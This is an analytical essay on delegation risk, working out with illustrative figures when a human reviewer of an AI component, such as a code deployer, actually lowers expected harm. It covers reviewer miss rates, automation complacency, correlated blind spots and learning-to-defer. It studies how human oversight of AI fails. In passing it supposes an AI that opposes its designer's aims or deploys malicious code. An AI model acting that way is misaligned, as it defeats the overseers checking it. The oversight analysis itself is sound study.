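# Replacing an AI component with a human reviewer: when it lowers delegation risk and when it only moves it

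## Delegation risk and three ways to put a human in an AI component's place

Organisations hand a growing share of their work to AI systems, including summarising documents, answering customers and releasing software. When an AI component makes too many mistakes, or serious ones, organisations often replace it with a person or have a person approve its output before it takes effect. People catch errors that software misses, but they also make their own, and they tend to check a machine less carefully the longer it has gone without a visible mistake. Whether the change lowers risk therefore depends partly on how often the AI fails, how often the person notices, how often the person spoils work that was fine, and how much harm each kind of failure causes.

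Delegation risk puts those quantities on one scale. It is the expected harm of handing a task to someone or something. For each way the task can go wrong, multiply the probability by the damage, then add up the products:

Delegation risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a research non-profit, built a framework around this sum and published it as a website, Delegation Risk. On its *About This Site* page, he says he wrote it within a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. He also says that its numbers are illustrative and that some details may be hallucinated. The figures are useful for following the arithmetic, but they are not evidence of how often real systems fail.

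Delegation Risk's *Glossary* defines a harm mode as one specific way in which a delegation can cause damage, such as leaking proprietary data. Each harm mode has its own probability and cost, and Gooen calls the full set the delegation exposure. A risk budget is the most delegation risk an organisation will accept for a system or component in a given period. The delegate can be an employee, a contractor or a piece of software, so a person who replaces an AI component is also a delegate and has harm modes too.

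### A research assistant with a budget of $2,000 a month

The main worked example in Delegation Risk is an AI research assistant with three components. A summarizer reads papers, a code deployer puts software into production, and a coordinator assigns the work.

| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
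| Summarizer | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

That makes $150 for the summarizer, $1,100 for the deployer and $520 for the coordinator, $1,770 in all. The organisation in the example accepts up to $2,000 a month, so the system is within budget. But the deployer takes up 55% of that budget, and Gooen's checklist in Delegation Risk's *Implementation Decision Guide* limits any single component to 50%.

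Gooen offers three remedies for the deployer. The organisation can add a verification step before deployment, which lowers the probability of harm, or cut the deployer's permissions, which lowers the damage. It can also replace the deployer with a "human-in-the-loop", which he says would "shift delegation exposure to human". He does not say that this third remedy lowers either the probability or the damage.

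He then works through the verification remedy but makes an error. The verifier is formally verified code (code with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification) that catches 99% of malicious deployments, so the $100 for malicious code falls to $1. Gooen puts the new total at $671, which is $150 plus $520 plus $1. This omits the $1,000 for buggy code, although nothing in the example makes bugs any rarer. With the $1,000 included, the total is $1,671. The verifier therefore saves $99 a month, not the $1,099 implied by the published total, and the deployer still takes slightly more than half the budget. Even if the verifier also caught 99% of the bugs, the total would be $681, not $671.

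The slip also affects a comparison with nuclear safety. Gooen finds the assistant's risk of roughly $8,000 a year (twelve times $671) comparable to a target of $10,000 a year for a nuclear plant. The corrected figure is about $20,000, twice the nuclear target. More importantly, ordinary bugs now make up 60% of the remaining risk, and the verifier does not catch them. If the organisation adds a human reviewer next, that person will need to.

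### The remedy without a price

In the decision guide's flowchart, a human in the loop is the last option for a system that is over its risk budget. The first step is to lower the probability of harm from the riskiest component through verification or redundancy. If that is impossible, the next step is to lower the damage by reducing permissions or scope, and then to split the component into smaller ones. After any of these changes, including adding a human, the user of the guide estimates probability times damage again.

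It is hard to know what risk multiplier to give a human reviewer. Gooen's table of rough multipliers for how the choice of implementation changes a component's risk has no row for a human. It lists five options: 0.1 for formally verified code, 0.3 for ordinary tested code, 0.5 for a narrow model fine-tuned on the task, 1.0 for a general language model under constraints, and 2.0 for a frontier model without constraints. A second table reserves 20–30% of the risk budget for actions that need human approval, on the ground that the "human absorbs residual risk". The glossary defines residual risk as the expected cost that remains after all controls, so it is hard to see how a person could absorb it. A $20,000 outage costs the same whoever approved the deployment. The person can make the outage less likely or shorter, and a multiplier for human review would have to estimate by how much.

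Other parts of the site fill only some of this gap. Delegation Risk's *FAQ & Common Objections* gives default failure probabilities for people who lack data, 0.1 for the output of a language model and 0.01 for code, but again gives no default for a person. Gooen does estimate the risk for people who do the task themselves. In *A Walk-Through*, a courier called Bob carries $1,000 across town at a delegation risk of $42.50 per delivery: $20 for losing the money, $10 for stealing it, $10 for arriving late and $2.50 for delivering only part of it. *Core Concepts* puts the delegation risk of an employee with authority to write cheques at $110, with clerical error, unauthorised payment and fraud as the harm modes. *A Walk-Through* also includes an overseer, Carol, who watches the couriers and sets their limits, but it gives no error rate for her.

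The same asymmetry appears in Delegation Risk's *Example* on autonomous code deployment, where a person must approve every release. That step has a budget of $500 a month, but this is a chosen ceiling that isn't based on an estimate of the approver's errors. The example lists "Human approves bad deploy" as a possible failure and rates its residual risk "medium". Delegation Risk's *Principles to Practice* does estimate the risk for the AI model that checks the release just before the human sees it, as a 1% chance of passing a bad release times $30,000, or $300 a month.

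One Delegation Risk page, *Psychology of Oversight*, does put figures on a reviewer. Gooen imagines an AI that errs 10% of the time and a complacent human who catches 30% of the errors but introduces new ones in 2% of cases. The AI's remaining errors (7%) and the human's new ones (2%) total about 9%. Gooen calls this "slightly worse than AI alone", which is wrong, because 9% is lower than 10%. He observes more plausibly that an organisation with such a reviewer would probably believe its error rate was below 1%. It would then set its risk budget on a figure nine times too low. The percentages are invented, like the rest, and they measure harm only if every error does equal damage.

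### Full replacement, approval review and selective review

"Replace with human-in-the-loop" runs together arrangements that have quite different effects on the sum.

In a full replacement, the human does the task and the AI component is removed. For example, a restaurant might switch off its AI phone line and have a waiter take the bookings again. The waiter's harm modes replace all of the AI's, so the comparison is between two complete lists, and estimating the waiter's delegation risk is in principle no harder than estimating Bob the courier's.

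Under approval review, the AI proposes and a human approves or rejects every output before it takes effect. Aalto University's course page *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use* recommends human review before action as a good default for drafting email, where the model writes the message and the user reads and sends it. The AI's harm modes all remain, but a harmful output now takes effect only if the reviewer approves it. Approval leaves the agent more autonomy than it may seem to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks five user roles from least to most agent autonomy and puts the approver fourth, after operator, collaborator and consultant and before observer.

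In selective review, a rule or a confidence score picks which outputs go to a human. Gooen's decision guide gives the example of a customer-support bot that issues small refunds automatically and logs them, but holds large ones for a person to review. This saves the reviewer's attention for cases where a mistake is expensive. However, the unreviewed outputs keep the AI's full error rate, so the bot could wrongly grant thousands of small refunds without any of them going to a reviewer.

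Under full replacement, an engineer would release the software by hand, and the engineer's own rate of releasing buggy code would replace the code deployer's 0.05. Under approval review, the organisation keeps the 0.05 and multiplies it by the share of bad releases that the engineer approves. Under selective review, it applies that reduction only to the releases the rule selects, such as those that touch the payment system.

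### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of faulty AI outputs that a reviewer lets through, which was 70% for Gooen's complacent human. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer blocks or changes for the worse. Whether review reduces total harm depends on how these two rates compare with the AI's own error rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

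Neither rate is fixed for a given person. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it usually works. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* associates it especially with heavy workloads and multitasking. Automation bias means using the machine's output in place of one's own checking, and so following its errors or overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Gooen describes how the two can reinforce each other. The AI does well at first, the overseer relaxes and then misses an error, and because nobody noticed it, the overseer's trust stays the same or grows.

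The remedy people usually propose is calibrated trust, which means relying on the AI to the degree that it is reliable, both overall and in each case. The case-by-case match matters more. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 5 of them faulty, and a reviewer accepts 95 and rejects 5. Overall, the reviewer's reliance matches the AI's reliability. But if the 5 rejected outputs were all good, the miss rate is 100% and the organisation has also lost 5 pieces of sound work.

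The reviewer and the AI may also have correlated failures, meaning that the reviewer tends to miss the same cases that the AI gets wrong. Delegation Risk's *Quick Reference* has a formula in which each layer of checking removes its own share of the remaining risk, so three checks that each catch 90% of problems leave only 0.1%. That holds if the checks fail independently. In Delegation Risk's *Common Mistakes*, Gooen warns that three such checks with shared blind spots might catch only 92% between them. His own deployment example looks vulnerable to this problem. The human approves a release after reading an AI model's report on whether a small trial release is healthy, and a person with little else to go on will tend to approve the releases that the model misjudged.

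An organisation can't measure its miss rate from its own logs, because an error that nobody noticed looks like a correct output. Gooen recommends planting known faults, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Less harm, or the same harm with someone else responsible

Suppose the engineer who approves deployments clicks "approve" without reading anything. The chance of buggy code is still 0.05 and the damage is still $20,000, so the delegation risk is still $1,000 a month. The only change is that the engineer is now responsible for the decision.

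Gooen's pages are inconsistent about whether a human reviewer lowers delegation risk or moves it. In Delegation Risk's *Quick Start*, a human gate lowers the probability of failure, as verification or redundancy does. In the research-assistant example, it shifts exposure. Delegation Risk's *Human-AI Delegation* adds a principle for mixed teams: when an AI violates trust, the responsibility lies with the human who trusted it. That may or may not be a fair way to assign blame (accident reports and court cases show where blame ends up in practice), but the principle has no term in the delegation risk sum.

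Responsibility can still affect the sum indirectly. Gooen lists named individual responsibility among his countermeasures to inattentive review, and people who must answer for a decision may read more carefully. If they do, the miss rate should fall, which an organisation can check. The false rejection rate may also rise, because a reviewer who fears blame for approving something has a reason to block too much. Making someone responsible does little good if they lack the time, information or authority to stop a bad output.

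*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes that last situation as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm. The paper defines human oversight in a way that separates harm from responsibility. Oversight is a deliberate human activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when they judge it necessary. The test of its effectiveness is "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". Likelihood and severity are the two factors in delegation risk, so an arrangement that lowers neither is not effective oversight, however clearly it assigns responsibility.

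Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways of passing it, each more demanding than the one before. One of their running examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In handover, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a radiologist would read the scan unaided when the tool can't process it. The human must understand the situation well enough to take control safely. In error detection, the human identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it, as when the radiologist rejects a false alarm. That depends on whether the error is detectable, whether this person can detect it, and whether the available intervention works.

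Synergy, the most demanding form, requires the human to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the human and AI together outperform either alone. It is the only one of the three forms for which Gaube and colleagues explicitly count the risks that human intervention introduces, so the false rejection rate matters as much here as the miss rate.

An organisation can gain from a reviewer without achieving synergy. If the pair does better than the AI alone, adding the reviewer has lowered the harm. But if the pair does worse than the human would have done alone, replacing the AI entirely would have lowered the harm further, setting aside cost and speed.

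## Calculating whether a human lowers the expected harm

For one harm mode, the code deployer's buggy releases, the expected harm per release is pD if nobody checks. Here p is the AI's fault rate, the share of its releases with a harmful bug, and D is the damage one such bug does. In Gooen's example, p is 0.05 and D is $20,000, so pD is $1,000. He counts this as a month's risk, which amounts to one release a month. The extra figures below are also illustrative.

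### Handing the whole task to a person

If an engineer replaces the AI component and takes over the releases, the expected harm changes from pD to hD, where h is the engineer's own fault rate. If the damage D stays the same, full replacement lowers the expected harm only if h is below p. An engineer who ships a harmful bug in 6% of releases raises the expected harm from $1,000 to $1,200, and the organisation also has to pay the engineer.

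The damage from a bug may depend on who releases the software, because someone who released it by hand might find the bug sooner. If that cuts the average cost of a bug to $15,000, the same engineer's expected harm is $900, and the replacement lowers expected harm after all.

The comparison also assumes that the human and the AI face the same tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) examine what happens without that assumption. They model a person deciding whether to let an AI agent choose which gambles to accept. The agent can err by accepting a bad gamble or rejecting a good one, and they weight each error by the money at stake. If the person and the agent would face the same gambles, the person should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no higher than their own. But an agent with more options faces different gambles,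 so the person must also count the gains from good decisions. For example, if an engineer who makes 10 releases a month replaces an equally accurate AI that makes 100, the monthly harm falls by 90%, but only because 90 releases no longer happen.

### Having a person approve each output

Under approval review, a release can go four ways. With probability p it is faulty, and the reviewer either misses the fault (with probability m, the miss rate), so that the damage D follows, or catches it. With probability 1 − p it is sound, and the reviewer either blocks it wrongly (with probability f, the false rejection rate), at a cost C, or lets it through. Two of the four outcomes do harm, and together they come to:

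Expected harm under approval review = pmD + (1 − p)fC

Review lowers the harm if this is less than pD, which is the same as saying that (1 − m)pD exceeds (1 − p)fC. The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents and the right side is the damage the reviewer causes. The reviewer's time isn't a harm mode, but somebody pays for it. With a labour cost of L per review, review pays only if:

(1 − m)pD > (1 − p)fC + L

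Suppose the engineer misses 20% of buggy releases and wrongly blocks 10% of sound ones, and each wrong block costs $500 in delay. The expected cost per release is then 0.05 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $200 for missed bugs and 0.95 × 0.1 × $500 = $47.50 for wrong blocks. Review therefore lowers the expected harm from $1,000 to about $248. If each review also takes $300 of the engineer's time, the total is about $548, still less than the $1,000 expected without review.

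The reviewer could be the same engineer who ships bugs in 6% of releases. A person who is worse than the AI at the task can still be a useful reviewer, because reviewing only requires spotting the AI's faults. If the reviewer and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, m would rise and the benefit would shrink.

With L at $300 and f unchanged, review is worth its cost only if (1 − m) × $1,000 exceeds $347.50, which requires m to be below about 0.65. Between roughly 0.65 and 0.95, review still lowers the harm, but by less than it costs. Gooen's complacent human, with a miss rate of 70%, would fall in this range. Above 0.95, the wrong blocks do more damage than the caught bugs would have done, so even free review would increase the harm.

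The false rejection rate hardly matters at these prices, since a reviewer who blocked every sound release would cause only $475 of delay. It matters a lot when blocking is expensive, as it might be if the release closes a security hole. At $5,000 per wrong block, a false rejection rate of 10% costs $475, and the net benefit of the review is just $25.

A better AI also weakens the case for review. At p = 0.02, the same engineer prevents $320 of damage per release and costs $349 in delay and time. The break-even fault rate is about 2.2%. This assumes that m stays at 0.2 as faults become rarer, which is optimistic about human attention.

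The formula omits the cost of fixing a release that the reviewer correctly rejects. If the fix also costs $500, it adds 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which changes little here but could matter where faults are common and rework is expensive.

### Why an average miss rate says little about malicious code

The deployer's other harm mode, malicious code, adds $100 of expected harm per release (0.0001 × $1,000,000). A reviewer with a 20% miss rate does not necessarily reduce this to $20 (0.2 × $100).

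Only about 1 in 500 faulty releases is malicious. A reviewer who misses 20% of both the bugs and the malicious code has an average miss rate of 20.0%, while one who misses 20% of the bugs and all of the malicious code has an average of 20.2%. No organisation could tell the two apart from these averages, yet the first leaves $20 of expected harm from malicious code and the second leaves the full $100. Weighting the misses by damage reveals the difference, giving a miss rate of 20% for the first reviewer and 27% for the second.

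The miss rate for malicious code is probably the higher of the two. Delegation Risk's *Delegation Risk Calculator* describes a probability of 0.0001 as "very rare, needs adversary", and an adversary will usually try to make the code look ordinary.

An organisation won't learn its reviewer's miss rate for malicious code from experience either, because at one release a day, a malicious one arrives every 27 years on average. Seeded errors help only if they are malicious code. The reviewer would have to catch 29 seeded attacks in a row for the organisation to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%.

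### The same money spent on a verifier or on narrower permissions

The table below compares the reviewer with the remedies that Gooen's decision guide puts ahead of a human. The verifier catches 99% of malicious code and no bugs, as in Delegation Risk's example. The narrower permissions halve the damage from either, perhaps because a new release reaches only half the servers on its first day. The reviewer catches 80% of bugs and, pessimistically, no malicious code.

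| Arrangement | Bugs | Malicious code | Wrong blocks | Expected harm | Harm plus labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $1,000 | $100 | $0 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Verifier | $1,000 | $1 | $0 | $1,001 | $1,001 |
| Narrower permissions | $500 | $50 | $0 | $550 | $550 |
| Reviewer | $200 | $100 | $48 | $348 | $648 |
| Reviewer and verifier | $200 | $1 | $48 | $249 | $549 |
| Reviewer and narrower permissions | $100 | $50 | $48 | $198 | $498 |

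The reviewer leaves the least harm of the three single remedies, but narrower permissions cost less once labour is included. The table makes the permissions and the verifier look better than they are, because it omits the engineering time needed to build both and the fact that a deployer with fewer permissions may get less done.

The reviewer and the verifier catch different faults, so adding one doesn't change the value of the other. The reviewer and the narrower permissions overlap, so the reviewer is worth less once the permissions are in place. Adding the reviewer to an unrestricted deployer is worth about $452 per release after labour costs. If the permissions have already halved the damage, the reviewer is worth about $52, and if they have cut it to a quarter, the reviewer costs more than they save. This is a decent argument for trying permissions first, as in the decision guide.

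An automated test suite that caught only 45% of bugs would also match the reviewer's net benefit, provided it raised no false alarms and cost almost nothing to run.

### Choosing which cases the human sees

So far, every release has been equally likely to be faulty. Suppose instead that 20 out of every 100 releases touch the payment system, and that 20% of those are faulty, compared with 1.25% of the other 80. The average is still 5%. With the same reviewer, checking a payment release prevents $3,200 of damage and costs $340 in wrong blocks and labour. Checking one of the others prevents $200 of damage and costs $349. Reviewing all 100 releases has a net benefit of $45,250, while reviewing only the payment releases has a net benefit of $57,200 and takes a fifth of the labour.

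Selective review applies the approval test to each case separately, using that case's own fault rate, miss rate and damage. It doesn't minimise expected harm, since reviewing only the payment releases leaves $36,800 of expected harm per 100 releases, compared with $24,750 if every release is reviewed. An organisation over its risk budget might reasonably pay for the extra reviews even though they cost more than they save.

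Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that trains a model to choose which cases to pass to someone else. An older method, rejection learning, sets a fixed penalty c for passing on a case, and the model answers only when it is at least 1 − c confident. The penalty is the same no matter who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would have it pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

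Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the exact rule for the simplest setting, in which every error counts the same. The model should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. In the notation above, the rule compares h with p for that case alone. They also allow for a cost of consulting the expert, which can represent labour.

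Under this rule, the expert decides the case alone, without approving an answer from the AI. Learning to defer therefore fully replaces the AI with a human on each deferred case, so the human's own error rate matters rather than the miss rate.

The rule can favour a human who is worse than the AI on average when it is applied case by case. Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers on two real datasets, one on whether defendants reoffend and one on patients' health. In one setup, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers flipped 30% of its answers for one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best systems trained to defer still outperformed both the model and the decision-maker. They deferred more often for the group where the decision-maker was reliable and less often for the other group.

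A simpler method is to train the model first, estimate how likely the model and the expert each are to be right, and assign each case to whichever is more likely. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail because a model with limited capacity will use some of it on cases the expert already handles perfectly. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model use that capacity for the other cases.

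A comparison of joint training with the confidence method used small photographs and a simulated annotator that drew on real people's labels and was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time, while the confidence method reached 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone. But the jointly trained system sent 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with 21% for the confidence method, so it used more than twice as much human labour.

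Picking cases by confidence had a worse side effect in another of their tests, which sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The simulated human's gap was only 0.03, but the combined system's was 0.449, roughly double the classifier's, because of how the tweets were divided between the human and the classifier.

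These experiments show that the selection rule matters, but they are weaker evidence about real reviewers. Neither paper put a live reviewer in the system, and both treat the human's accuracy on a case as fixed, regardless of what else the system sends the reviewer. More recent mathematical work covers experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026) and experts who receive advice (*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, 2026).

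*Prescribing Partnership* reports a result from clinical coding, the job of translating medical records into standard codes. A system chose what to delegate to a language model based on the model's uncertainty and the importance of the task. Its F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and omissions, was 0.82 compared with 0.74, and it took 45% less effort. F1 does not weight errors by the damage they do, so it is hard to say how much harm the system avoided.

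### A rule of thumb for placing approvals

Few organisations know the AI's and the reviewer's error rates for each kind of case. The decision guide on Delegation Risk gives a rule that doesn't require them. If nobody can reverse an action within an hour, a human must approve it. If the action is reversible and a mistake would cost less than $1,000, the AI can act alone and log what it did. If a mistake would cost more, a human approves the action first unless it is urgent. For urgent actions, the human approves similar actions in batches, or the system delays each action for a set time while the human decides.

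Reversibility belongs in the rule because it lowers D even when the reviewer has missed the fault. Delegation Risk's deployment example relies on this. After the trial release succeeds, the system waits 15 minutes so that someone can cancel the full release, and the system can automatically roll back a bad release.

But the rule ignores the cost of review, and the right threshold depends heavily on it. With the engineer's $300 review, and the same miss and false rejection rates as before, checking for a $1,000 mistake is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 41% of the time. If a quick look at a refund costs $5 and a wrong block costs $10, checking for a mistake of the same size is worthwhile once the AI's fault rate passes about 0.75%. Another Delegation Risk page, the quick reference, requires human review only above $10,000, which is ten times the rule's threshold. For a $300 review,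 that is close to the break-even point at the deployer's 5% fault rate. Either threshold could be right for some kind of review.

The rule for irreversible actions seems too strict. Taken literally, it requires a person to approve every email an AI sends, however trivial, since nobody can unsend an email. A reviewer with hundreds of trivial emails to approve is unlikely to read the important ones carefully.

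### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a general formula for the effect of oversight:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the AI system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, provided that harm happens exactly when a failed output takes effect. Under approval review, that probability is the miss rate, so the formula is the same as pmD in different notation.

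The formula's main use is deciding where to spend money. According to Srivastava and Sah, most validation budgets go toward making the model more accurate, although oversight also lowers the expected loss. Halving the miss rate reduces that loss as much as halving the failure rate, so an organisation should spend its next dollar on whichever it can lower more cheaply. Srivastava and Sah also add the costs of automation and oversight to the expected loss and look for the level of automation with the lowest total. That level falls as failures become more likely or more severe.

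The formula counts losses only when the AI fails, so it has no term for false rejections. Srivastava and Sah's example is a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month, with a failure rate of 3% and an average loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. They assume that 85% of failures do harm under high automation and 15% under human review. Human review therefore cuts the expected loss from $1,275,000 a month to $225,000, and the net benefit is $950,000 after the $100,000 cost of the reviewers.

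If those reviewers also refused 10% of the 970 sound applications, each wrong refusal would have to cost nearly $9,800 to cancel the benefit, so the omission probably doesn't reverse the result here. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the reviewers catch 85% of all failures, but the example requires review only for approvals above $10,000, so they can't catch any failures on smaller loans.

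The 85% and the 15% are assumptions, and real values are hard to find. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* applies the same formula to 203 financial incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. When a failure occurred, highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm as human-supervised ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, so the true ratio could be modest. The study also relied on keywords to classify the incidents, and a database of publicly reported incidents will contain few of the failures that reviewers caught, which are needed to calculate a miss rate.

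Srivastava and Sah suggest that a credible study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation. It would also need experts to judge how automated each system was, and a count of the deployments where nothing went wrong. To separate the failure rate from the chance of harm, organisations would have to log near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they took effect. Their list of unknowns includes how steeply the chance of harm rises with automation and whether the AI's failure rate is the same at every level of automation. The failure rate might differ because a team that expects a human to catch mistakes could test its model less thoroughly.

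One accident isn't enough to estimate these numbers. Srivastava and Sah try to estimate one from the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They treat that loss as the expected loss, assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of doing harm, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment. But expected loss is an average over all deployments, including the uneventful ones, and the firm lost the $440 million in a single deployment.

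### When the probabilities are guesses or the damage is ruinous

The break-even miss rate of 0.65 holds only for a fault rate of 5%. An organisation with no data on its software-releasing AI could justify either of Delegation Risk's defaults, 0.1 for language models or 0.01 for code. At 0.1, the $300 review pays until the miss rate reaches 0.83. At 0.01, the unreviewed risk is only $200, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved. Delegation Risk's *Estimates Registry* warns that single-number estimates lead to poor decisions near such thresholds, and recommends using a range for each probability and damage instead.

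The damage is also uncertain and usually skewed, with mostly short outages and a few disastrous ones. Delegation Risk's *Risk Calculator* models this with a lognormal distribution, in which rare, very large losses pull the average above the median. At its high-variation setting, the average is about three times the median. If $20,000 is the median cost of a bug rather than the average, the unreviewed risk is therefore about $3,100 per release, and the review is worth its cost as long as the miss rate is below 0.89.

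Even a correctly calculated average can be misleading for malicious code. A firm with $500,000 in the bank would not survive the million-dollar breach, even if the expected harm is only $100 per release. At one release a day, the chance of at least one malicious release within a year is about 3.6%, and the firm should probably care more about that figure than about the $100. A commenter in *Rethinking expected value*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an insurer can rely on a 0.1% rate because it covers millions of people, whereas a catastrophe that can happen only once has no such pool to average over.

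Sometimes nobody can put a sensible probability on the AI working against its owner. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) compares delegation policies by two payoffs, one for an AI that shares the designer's aims and one for an AI that opposes them. The designer doesn't have to make up a probability, but still has to decide how low a worst-case payoff to accept in exchange for a better best case. In the unrestricted version of the model in the paper's April draft, every gain in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst.

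The calculation leaves out any harm mode that nobody has listed, whatever probabilities are used. Delegation Risk says in its *Introduction* that AI systems may have capabilities, and so harm modes, that their owners haven't identified. A human may have an advantage over a verifier here, because the verifier checks a release against its specification, while an engineer reading the same release might notice something that nobody had thought to specify. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but its dollar value is very hard to estimate.

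## Models of the reviewer: why the miss rate depends on the AI

In the break-even calculations, the miss rate, m, depended only on the reviewer. An engineer who missed 20% of buggy releases would miss 20% however good or bad the code deployer was. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong. The AI's weaknesses determine which faults the reviewer has to find, and its record affects how suspicious the reviewer is. Once the AI fails rarely enough, hardly anyone will notice if the reviewer stops reading.

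The examples below keep the deployer's illustrative numbers: a 5% fault rate, $20,000 of damage per bug and $500 for each sound release the reviewer blocks.

### Blind spots that the reviewer shares with the AI

Nuclear engineers have quantified human checking for decades. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain presented an early version in 1962, and Guttmann and Swain published the final one in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). Boring and Gertman (2016) explain how it handles a checker in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*. To estimate the probability that an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position and nobody catches it, the analyst multiplies the probability of the error by the probability that the checker fails to detect it, which is again p times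 m. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP that Swain developed later, uses 0.1 as the probability that a recovery of this kind fails.

The multiplication is correct only if m is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults. THERP calls two tasks independent if the chance of failing at one is the same whether or not the other has failed, and dependent otherwise. For an AI and its reviewer, the baseline is the reviewer's miss rate on faults unrelated to the AI's weaknesses, such as bugs written by colleagues. If the reviewer misses a larger share of the AI's bugs, the two are dependent.

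THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. SPAR-H, a simpler method that derives its error probabilities from THERP, gives an equation for each level. The table applies these equations to an engineer whose baseline miss rate is 20%.

| Dependence | Miss rate given the AI's fault | Result for m = 0.2 | Damage from missed bugs, per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 20% | $200 |
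| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 24% | $240 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 31% | $314 |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 60% | $600 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | $1,000 |

The equations can be read as a mixture of two cases, one in which the reviewer repeats the AI's failure and one in which they check as well as usual. The reviewer repeats the failure half of the time at high dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and one time in twenty at low dependence. So at high dependence, even a reviewer with a baseline miss rate of zero would miss half of the AI's faults. Training the engineer until the baseline falls from 20% to 10% only lowers the actual miss rate from 60% to 55%. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate lowers it to 31%, even with the baseline still at 20%. With the $300 of labour per review from the earlier example and the same 10% false rejection rate, review is worth about $52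 per release at high dependence, and at complete dependence it adds cost with no benefit.

A reviewer's level of dependence can be set with the SPAR-H worksheets, which Kelly and Boring (2009) reproduce in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*. The level depends on whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the second task brings additional cues. Two tasks by the same crew, close in time and in the same place, are completely dependent. If a different crew does the second task, dependence is moderate when the task follows soon after the first and low when it follows much later. Additional cues matter only when the same crew returns to the task after some time, and they then lower the dependence by one level.

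This is sensible advice for human teams, but it is hard to apply to an AI. Suppose an engineer approves the deployer's release immediately, on the same screen. If the deployer and the engineer count as one crew, the worksheet treats them as completely dependent and the review is worthless. If they count as two crews, dependence is moderate and the engineer catches 69% of the bugs. The worksheet doesn't settle which is right, because its designers had human crews in mind. I expect the cues to matter more here than the crew, because an engineer who runs separate tests has information that the AI didn't use, even if the two count as one crew.

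THERP also distinguishes dependence from a general loss of performance. Stress that makes someone worse at every task raises m but doesn't create dependence. Stress creates dependence if it changes how people relate to each other's work, for example if operators start deferring to the shift supervisor when they normally wouldn't. A rushed engineer who reads everything less carefully has a higher m, but no added dependence on the AI. An engineer who starts approving whatever the AI recommends has become dependent on it and will let its faults through.

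These numbers are uncertain and may not apply in other settings. Ronald Boring writes in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012) that analysts often had to supplement scarce data with expert judgment, and that THERP is becoming dated for newer technology. His course with Gertman includes an example in which THERP's error rates for routine tasks imply that a concert pianist will play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in the first movement of a Mozart concerto. An analyst who took 31% as the miss rate of people who review AI-written code could be just as far off.

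### More checkers, and checkers who read the AI's summary

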